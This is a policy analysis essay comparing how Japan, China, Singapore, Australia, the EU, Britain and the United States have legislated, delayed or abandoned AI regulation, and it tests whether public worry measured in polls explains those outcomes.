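Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister, requires a national AI plan and tells companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but they cannot fine anyone under the act. Existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and fraud, still apply.

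Japanese attitudes toward AI are mixed. People are not very nervous about AI, and more than 60 percent expect it to create more jobs than it eliminates, according to Stanford HAI. But only 23 percent think current safeguards are adequate, one of the three lowest shares in the Melbourne study, and 32 percent trust the government to regulate AI responsibly. Both figures may be low partly because respondents were reluctant to agree. Many did have an opinion on safeguards, though, since half of the Japanese respondents in the Melbourne study disagreed that they were adequate and 27 percent were neutral.

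In its outline of Japan's AI bill, the Cabinet Office said the law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and because many citizens were anxious about the technology. The bill dealt mostly with the first problem. In early 2024, members of the governing Liberal Democratic Party had proposed binding duties for developers of the most powerful models. Business groups preferred guidelines, and an official expert panel recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures wherever possible. The bill therefore gave companies and ministries most of what they wanted, and its response to public anxiety was a government power to investigate.

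### China

China has had binding AI rules for longer than any of the other four. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, introduced separate rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media in January 2023 and generative AI that August. A company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label content made by AI.

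Much of this regulation concerns the content AI may generate, and the state's interest in controlling information explains it better than public worry. Companies and scholars still affected the details. The regulator's draft on generative AI would have required training data and output to be accurate. After public comments, the regulator instead asked companies in the final version to take measures to improve accuracy, and it excluded systems the public cannot use. Legal scholars have published drafts of a general AI law, and the government listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025.

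Surveys find that the Chinese public is largely content with AI. In the Melbourne study, 69 percent of Chinese respondents considered safeguards adequate, and 49 percent knew of a law or policy on AI, the highest share of any country. Stanford HAI lists China and Indonesia as the countries most excited about AI in the Ipsos data, with fewer than half of respondents nervous. These were online samples in a country where criticising the government can be risky, so true levels of satisfaction and excitement are probably lower. The Chinese public also cannot use elections to influence AI law.

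### Singapore

Singapore has the most trusting public in the Ipsos survey and no general AI law. Since 2019 the government has published voluntary frameworks, including one for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. It also offers AI Verify, a set of tools companies can use to test their own systems. Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found the organisation that develops it.

Singapore has used compulsory rules for narrow problems. In 2024 its parliament banned realistic AI-altered videos, images and recordings that misrepresent candidates during an election. Singapore also has its own reasons to avoid a broad law, since it is a small market that relies on attracting foreign companies.

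Singaporeans worry about AI despite their trust. Fifty-eight percent told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, slightly more than the world average. They were also excited, and 52 percent in the Melbourne study thought safeguards were adequate. People who are nervous about AI but believe the government will step in when necessary have little reason to demand a law now.

### Australia

In September 2024 Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for the most general models, after a consultation in which many respondents asked for stronger protection. The guardrails included risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. The public was receptive. Australians were the most nervous of the 30 nations in the Ipsos survey, and only 30 percent in the Melbourne study thought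 safeguards were adequate.

Husic lost the post after the election of May 2025 and then argued for a single AI law. That August the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body made up largely of economists, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had found gaps in existing law. Technology companies and business groups also wanted to rely on existing laws, while trade unions and many AI researchers wanted binding rules. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 set the guardrails aside and left AI to existing laws and regulators. It also promised an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise the regulators.

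Public opinion probably did not cause this reversal. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share wanting regulation was 71 percent each time. Between the proposal and the plan, the minister and the economic advice changed, and the government's priorities shifted toward raising productivity.

Australians' trust in their country to regulate AI may have made it easier for the government to drop its proposal. Poushter and colleagues found that 65 percent trusted Australia to regulate AI effectively, including 55 percent of those who were more concerned than excited about AI. People must also know about a proposal to be angry when it is dropped, and outside a few countries such as Singapore, fewer than 17 percent of people in advanced economies knew of any AI law or policy where they lived.

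### Do more worried publics get stricter rules?

The five countries fall into three levels of strictness. China and South Korea have binding AI rules with penalties, Japan has a general law without penalties, and Singapore and Australia have no general AI law. In eight pairs of these countries, one is stricter than the other. If worry produced strict rules, the stricter country in each pair should usually have the more nervous public.

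On Ipsos's measure of nervousness, the opposite is true in six of the eight pairs. Singaporeans and Australians are each more nervous than the Chinese, the South Koreans and the Japanese. Only South Korea and Japan fit, with 40 percent of South Koreans nervous and 29 percent of Japanese. The order is reversed in Pew's survey, where 28 percent of Japanese and 16 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned. The published figures for China and Japan are too imprecise to show which public is more nervous.

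The claim that greater public worry leads to stricter AI law does not hold across these five countries, although they are too few to establish the reverse. Japan comes closest to fitting it, with fairly little public worry and a light law, but by the same logic its public's low confidence in existing safeguards should have led to a stricter law. Australia fits only for the 15 months when its proposed guardrails were still under consideration. The United States does not fit, because its public is worried but it has no comprehensive federal AI law.

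Strict rules could instead make people less worried, as Wlezien's thermostat model would predict. Of the five countries, China has the strictest rules and the highest share of people who consider safeguards adequate. But the share was even higher in India, at 73 percent, and India has no general AI law. Pew found that 89 percent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share of any country surveyed. Answers about safeguards seem to depend more on how people feel about their government than on what the law requires.

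The histories of these laws suggest that elites drove them. In South Korea and Japan, officials and legislators wanted an AI industry and wrote laws to promote one, and companies then won light penalties or none. In China, the regulator wanted control over content. In Australia, the guardrails depended on one minister, and unions and researchers could not save them once the government was listening to economists and business groups. Public worry may still influence which harms governments address first, because voters can easily understand concrete dangers such as sexual images in South Korea and faked election videos in Singapore.

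## The European Union's postponed duties and Britain's promised AI bill

Australia's government dropped its proposed AI guardrails before they became law. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024 but postponed its main duties in 2026. Britain's Labour Party promised a narrower law in 2024, covering only the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by December 2026. Yet large majorities in both the EU and Britain told pollsters they wanted rules for AI.

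There are three likely reasons why such a majority might not get its way. Voters may give the issue so little weight that politicians lose nothing by ignoring the majority. Elites may be united on the other side. Or people may want regulation in general but have no opinion on the particular rule or date that politicians are deciding, so that nobody has clearly overruled them.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

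The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, requires companies to disclose some other uses, and leaves most software alone. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. Or its purpose may appear on a list in the Act, which includes choosing job applicants, marking exams, scoring people for credit and assessing asylum claims.

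A company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants must first identify and reduce the risks, check the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation and make the software keep logs. It must also design the software so that a person can overrule it, test its accuracy and security, and register it in an EU database. An employer who buys the software must put a trained person in charge of it and tell staff representatives before using it on employees. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

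These duties mostly concern everyday unfairness and error, so they are only loosely safety-oriented AI policy. A separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, fits the term better. It requires companies that build the largest models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. It took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies under it a year later.

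### The campaign for delay

The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Six months later Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had requested. He argued that the EU had too many rules for technology companies and that the AI Act overlapped with data protection law. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until their drawbacks were clearer.

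Businesses had already asked for more. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI company Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules on general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause.

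The Commission changed its mind within five months. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in June, and on 18 November France and Germany jointly asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The next day the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The American government was also complaining about European technology rules during trade talks, though it is hard to say how much this mattered.

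The part of the package that amends the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
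| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The company heads therefore got 16 of the 24 months they wanted for the listed uses, 12 months for AI in products, and no delay for general-purpose models. One reason for the last may be that the chapter on general-purpose models was already in force when the Commission made its proposal, so a delay would have meant suspending it.

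Some critics of the Act, unlike the unions, were disappointed that the changes did not go further. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because legislators had delayed what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them.

### What Europeans told pollsters

Eurobarometer, the EU's official polling series, interviews about 1,000 people in most member states. In its spring 2024 survey on AI at work, 84 percent said AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Over 60 percent also viewed robots and AI at work positively, and more than 70 percent thought they raised productivity. Large majorities supported workplace rules, such as protecting employees' privacy and involving them when an employer adopts new technology.

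Those answers come close to the purpose of the high-risk duties, but they are weak evidence of what respondents would have thought about postponing them. "Careful management" could mean a law, a company policy or an agreement with a union. Someone who wanted a law might still have accepted a 16-month delay if told that the technical standards were not ready. Eurobarometer could not have asked about the delay because nobody had yet proposed it. Europeans also had some trust in the authorities involved. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China to do so.

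Organised groups were much more definite. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions signed a letter against the Omnibus, which also proposed changes to data protection law. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argued that large technology companies would benefit most. The European Trade Union Confederation wanted the EU to add a separate law on algorithms at work. Imogen Parker of Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in an opinion article, *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), that both the EU and Britain were choosing lighter rules while the public favoured stricter ones.

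### The case for delay, and the replies

The best argument for delay concerns harmonised standards, technical documents that turn a law's general wording into procedures a company can follow. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how to measure it. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it has obeyed the law unless they can show otherwise. Without a standard, the company has to interpret "appropriate" itself and risk a fine.

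The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. According to the European Parliament briefing, the bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, two months after the duties for listed uses were originally due to start. Many national governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act.

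Cost is the other main argument, especially for small firms. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs for certain high-risk systems. At the top of that range, a start-up with one such product and annual sales of €500,000 would spend about 8 percent of those sales on compliance, while a company with sales of €50 million would spend less than 0.1 percent on the same product. Rules with a fixed cost per product can therefore protect large companies from small competitors.

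Opponents of the delay had good replies to both arguments. Standards are optional, and companies can show in other ways that they meet the law. The general-purpose chapter took effect without any harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested them. Companies use a code of practice instead, although it gives them no presumption of conformity. Companies also help write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies. That weakens the claim that industry was simply waiting for someone else, though it does not show that companies worked slowly on purpose.

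Mills points out that a later deadline gives companies more time but does not make compliance cheaper. Small firms needed simpler duties more than a later deadline, and the Omnibus did simplify some obligations for smaller organisations. Legislators could have passed those simplifications without postponing the duties for everyone.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. Software for ranking applicants that goes on sale in mid-2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale.

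The lack of finished standards justified some delay, but not necessarily a delay to fixed dates. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for and harder to extend quietly. But in October 2026, about 13 months before the first new deadline, all but one of the standards were still in development. If they are late again, companies can argue for another delay on the same grounds that succeeded in 2025.

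### Why the same amendment contained a new ban

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, places the ban, the delays and the relief for smaller organisations within a debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

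The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Around the new year, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. The images caused an outcry across Europe, and both Parliament and the national governments added a ban to their versions of the text.

This ban was easier to pass than the high-risk duties, partly because the harm was easy to picture and its victims could describe it to journalists. Few companies wanted to defend the product, and most would have to change little to comply. Legislators could also ban apps that undress people in images without waiting for standards. Supporting the ban also let members of Parliament vote for a postponement without appearing to abandon regulation, though this is a guess about their motives. Public anger about sexual images similarly helped push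 South Korea's law.

In 2026, legislators used one law to delay duties that few voters had heard of and to add a ban that most voters would understand at once, so they did not simply turn against AI rules.

### Britain's promise

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election campaign to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was closer to safety-oriented AI policy than most of the EU's AI Act, and it would have affected perhaps ten companies. Labour won a large majority, and in July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, read this as a sign that the government would concentrate on developers of the most powerful models and would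 not copy the EU.

The government did not introduce the bill. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article published some 20 months later, criticised the government for producing neither a bill nor a consultation, although people had expected a draft by the end of 2024. Meanwhile, ministers had made AI part of their plan for economic growth. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted an action plan to build data centres and spread AI through the economy. A month later Britain declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

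The next King's Speech, in May 2026, announced 37 bills. None was about AI regulation, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted. The closest was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let regulators temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could test new products, including AI products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). In two years, the government's main legislative proposal affecting AI companies went from binding rules to temporary relief from rules.

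Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. In September a government spokesperson said that ministers should not assume existing law would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). But Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer interviewed for the article thought this was an overstatement. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but the law does not forbid training as such. It also does not protect them from models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

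### What British voters wanted

The best evidence on British opinion is again the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of 3,513 adults, run with the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the fieldwork took place in November 2024 on a probability panel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 percent would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62 percent in the previous survey. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points between samples of this size. NatCen found that people of all political orientations shared the view that regulation would make them more comfortable.

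People can feel more comfortable with a law without demanding one, but respondents in this survey also supported particular powers. Eighty-eight percent thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. More than three quarters wanted government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety. A year later, further polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, described in *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), found 89 percent support for an independent AI regulator.

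Campaigners have obtained results that look even stronger. In January 2025 the polling company YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI. Of those questioned, 87 percent would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, and 60 percent would ban the development of AI smarter than humans. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, and the questions did not mention any drawbacks, such as a delay before British users got new products.

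Worry seems to have grown since then. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026, followed a week of public warnings about AI. But YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, found that half of Britons used AI every week despite their concerns about privacy and trust. Ministers could infer from this that people would dislike losing access to new models. Campaigners could reply that people also want safety rules for cars and medicines, which they use regularly.

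The public's preference and the growth agenda may be compatible. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that strongly favours rapid adoption of AI, argued in *What the UK thinks about AI* that building public trust would speed up adoption. If so, a safety law could help growth, and a minister who rejects one for the sake of growth may be misjudging the interests of British business.

### The campaign in Parliament

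Backbench pressure for a law increased as the government's interest faded. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers, about 7 percent of Parliament, had supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included a former defence secretary and a former AI minister. Because members chose whether to sign, the list shows how many were willing to support the call publicly, but not what the typical member thought.

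Select committees, the cross-party groups that examine government policy, are a better guide to considered opinion in Parliament. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to risk. The government stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply of 20 November, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

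Two days before that reply, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out ten gaps in British AI policy. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour, the governing party. The committee praised the AI Security Institute, which tests new models, but emphasised that it is not a regulator and that developers cooperate with it voluntarily. The state has no legal power to examine a model before release, require developers to report incidents, or halt a dangerous product. Whistleblowers at AI companies also have too little protection. The committee recommended specific laws for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and separate measures on digital rights, criminal misuse and international cooperation.

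Several of these proposals match what voters had told pollsters they wanted, especially the power to halt a dangerous product and independent checks on companies' safety claims.

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees. Three days earlier, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had disrupted benefit claims, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. He quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He also set out four principles, which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good.

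Burnham's principles on openness and independent checks closely resemble the committee's proposals. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles and asked whether the companies would accept them. The prime minister answered that people in the AI laboratories, including Anthropic, were themselves worried and thought intervention was needed (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

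The disagreement was about which policy instrument to use. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. National legislation would come after the summit, and the government has set no date for it. Burnham accepted that governments might have to act before then.

### Would a law cost Britain access to new models?

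On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's clearest reason for not legislating. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed a legal duty to test frontier models before release because companies might respond by keeping their newest models out of Britain. Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that dealing with those risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

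Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the best models, and Britain is a small part of their market. If a company withholds a model from Britain, criminals elsewhere can still use it for cyberattacks on British people. A law that drove companies away could therefore leave Britain with less information and about the same danger.

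The EU offers some evidence of how companies respond to AI rules. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still sell their models there. In 2024 Apple delayed some AI features in the EU and Meta withheld some models, but they mainly blamed competition and data protection law. However, the EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company might accept rules there that it would not accept from Britain alone.

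Byrne replied that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain even if companies build it elsewhere, as it does for imported cars. The business committee's report also exposes a weakness in the access argument. If ministers fear losing voluntary access and so avoid any rule that companies dislike, the companies can in effect veto the rules. Voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide.

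The government may already be seeking some of these powers through a different bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that ministers had added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the bill did not fully deal with the challenges of AI. If the clause becomes law, ministers could still impose part of what Labour promised in 2024 without a separate AI bill, provided they were willing to use it.

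### Why the majorities lost

The three explanations fit the cases to different degrees.

| | EU delay of high-risk duties | EU ban on nudification apps | Britain's AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Low | High after the Grok images | Low until autumn 2026 |
| Elites | Companies and governments mostly for delay | Nearly all for the ban | Divided |
| Public view of the instrument | Vague | Clear | Clear on powers, untested on costs |
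| Result | Delay of 12 to 16 months | In force since 2 December 2026 | No bill |

All three explanations apply to the EU's delay, so the case cannot show which mattered most. The start date of a product-safety rule is the sort of subject on which Culpepper expects business to do well, and company heads, national governments and eventually the Commission all wanted the delay. The unions and consumer groups that disagreed had members but little influence over the votes in Parliament. Eurobarometer's respondents had no known view on the date, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the EU defied them.

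Britain is a better test because the explanations can be told apart there. Elites were divided, with select committees, the government's own AI institute and some AI company staff all calling for some form of intervention. Voters were also fairly specific about the powers they wanted, although pollsters did not tell them that those powers might delay new models. The remaining explanation is AI's low salience, combined with the government's control over parliamentary time. In 2025 British voters were far more likely to name the economy, immigration or health than AI as the country's main problem. A government that faces no electoral penalty can break a promise by never introducing the bill, and ministers never asked Members of Parliament to vote on regulation.

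AI began to become a more prominent issue in the autumn of 2026, with the public warnings, the rise in worry that YouGov recorded and the attack on the benefits system. The government responded within weeks. Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda, and the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting public services. These measures were quicker to introduce than a bill and placed no obligations on AI companies.

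## Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

British ministers avoided a vote on AI rules by never introducing a bill. In the United States, state legislatures can pass AI laws whether or not Congress does, so companies that wanted fewer state rules had to ask Congress to override them. Members of Congress tried to do so in 2025 and again in 2026, but no attempt had succeeded by December 2026.

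*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws*, a report by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, distinguishes ordinary preemption from a moratorium. Ordinary preemption replaces state laws with a federal one, while a moratorium stops states from acting for some years and need not put any federal rule in place. Washington's first attempt to override state AI laws was a moratorium.

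### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 House Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The proposed text, given in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, barred states for ten years from enforcing any law, existing or new, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. IAPP reported that the House added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties and passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May.

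The sponsors put the ban in a tax bill because of Senate procedure. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 seats. The tax bill could pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but the Byrd rule requires provisions in such bills to concern federal spending or revenue. The House therefore tied the ban to $500 million for AI systems at the Department of Commerce, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The Institute for Law & AI thought this link was far too weak. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, had found that even a higher minimum wage had "merely incidental" effects on the budget, although it would have changed federal spending substantially.

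Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states taking federal broadband funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Cruz's side said the condition applied only to a new $500 million, an average of $10 million per state. The Center for American Progress thought the wording probably covered the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme, an average of $850 million per state. Governors would find the larger sum much harder to turn down.

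### Who broke with the ban

The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. Their main argument was that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China.

Democrats opposed the ban but were in the minority in both chambers, so its passage depended on Republicans. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from the committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. These officials were defending their own powers and their states' broadband money. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and faked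 sexual images, and Common Sense Media, one of the largest, led a coalition of 77 organisations.

Populist Republicans objected to the companies themselves. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast to urge listeners to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty", according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. Davis also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban and would otherwise have voted no. The bill passed 215 to 214, so her no vote would have defeated it.

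Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had the most influence on the outcome. She agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and on copying a person's voice or likeness. Tennessee's country music industry had championed a law on such copying. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety groups feared that companies would use this phrase to challenge almost any of the exempted laws. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement on 30 June. Axios attributed her decision mainly to her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for a federal law on children's online safety.

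Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

### What the 99 votes measured

Removing the ban took 51 votes, so four Republicans were enough if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported removal. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment, and Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had criticised the ban in public. Once those four opposed it, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted for removal. The tax bill later passed by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, so Republican leaders could not risk losing another senator over a side issue.

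Opponents of the ban interpreted the vote differently. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it a sign of how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). The Center for American Progress, which also opposed the ban, concluded in a report that the ban failed because of how Cruz had drafted it to fit the budget rules, not because nearly all senators rejected the idea. This explanation is more convincing because the think tank would have benefited from claiming a landslide.

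Cruz told reporters that the five-year version could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that Trump had called it a "terrific agreement", PBS reported. If Cruz was right about the Senate, one senator's decision mattered more than the polls. But the House would still have had to approve the new version, and Greene had promised to vote against any bill that contained the ban.

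The polls available to senators in June 2025 came mostly from the ban's opponents. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports a survey of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights, a Republican-leaning polling company. Fifty-nine percent opposed the ban, and Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31 percent. Eighty-one percent agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines". The 59 percent is the better measure of opposition because that statement includes an argument against the ban.

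A plainer question produced a similar result. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports a YouGov survey of 763 people who voted in 2024. The institute, a conservative research group that had criticised the ban, asked whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Fifty-five percent were opposed, 18 percent in favour and 27 percent unsure. The institute noted that Americans had not known about the provision when the House passed it. The polls therefore show how voters reacted when a pollster described the ban, not that many voters were following the issue.

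### The defence bill and a contest of polls

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. Trump called for a single federal standard the next day. The Byrd rule does not apply to a defence bill, but the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans had to win over at least seven Democrats. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders in protest (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). In December, Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

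Both sides published polls in the last week of November. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, published *National AI Toplines* (2025), which covers 2,257 likely voters. The Institute for Family Studies also repeated its summer question, adapted to the defence bill.

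| Sponsor and date | What respondents chose between | For overriding states (%) | Against (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Supporting or opposing a ten-year block | 18 | 55 | 27 |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Supporting or opposing a block in the defence bill | 19 | 57 | 24 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Allowing or not allowing states to make their own AI laws | 35 | 52 | 12 |
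| Demand Progress, November 2025 | One national standard, or a national minimum that states may exceed | 34 | 53 | 13 |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy, or 50 separate state policies | 71 | 29 | Not offered |

TechNet's result looks like the opposite of the others, but the same public could have given all of them. TechNet did not offer a national minimum that states may exceed, and it gave respondents no way to say they were unsure. Demand Progress found that 34 percent wanted a single standard even when those options were available. To reach TechNet's 71 percent, another 37 points would have to come from the remaining 66:

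(71 − 34) / (53 + 13) = 37 / 66 = 56 percent.

Both polls could be right if just over half of the people who were unsure or preferred a national minimum chose "one national policy" when the alternative was 50 different ones.

Each sponsor also opened with a question that favored its side. Demand Progress asked whether people trusted technology companies to put safety first, and 70 percent said they did not. TechNet asked how worried people were that China might be winning the race on AI. After a further series of statements about the cost of state laws, TechNet's 71 percent rose only to 75.

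On 26 November, YouGov asked 14,928 adults whether they would support the federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI". The question had no visible sponsor. The five published shares were 14, 20, 17, 19 and 30 percent. If these follow the usual order, from strong support to "not sure", 34 percent were in favour, 36 percent were against and 30 percent were unsure. That would be a much closer result than the opponents' polls found.

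### The December order and the bills of 2026

On 11 December 2025, after Congress had declined to act, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation based on a statute can override it, and a court decides whether it does. The order therefore relied on pressure. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave child safety to the states, which suggests that the White House had learned from Blackburn's withdrawal.

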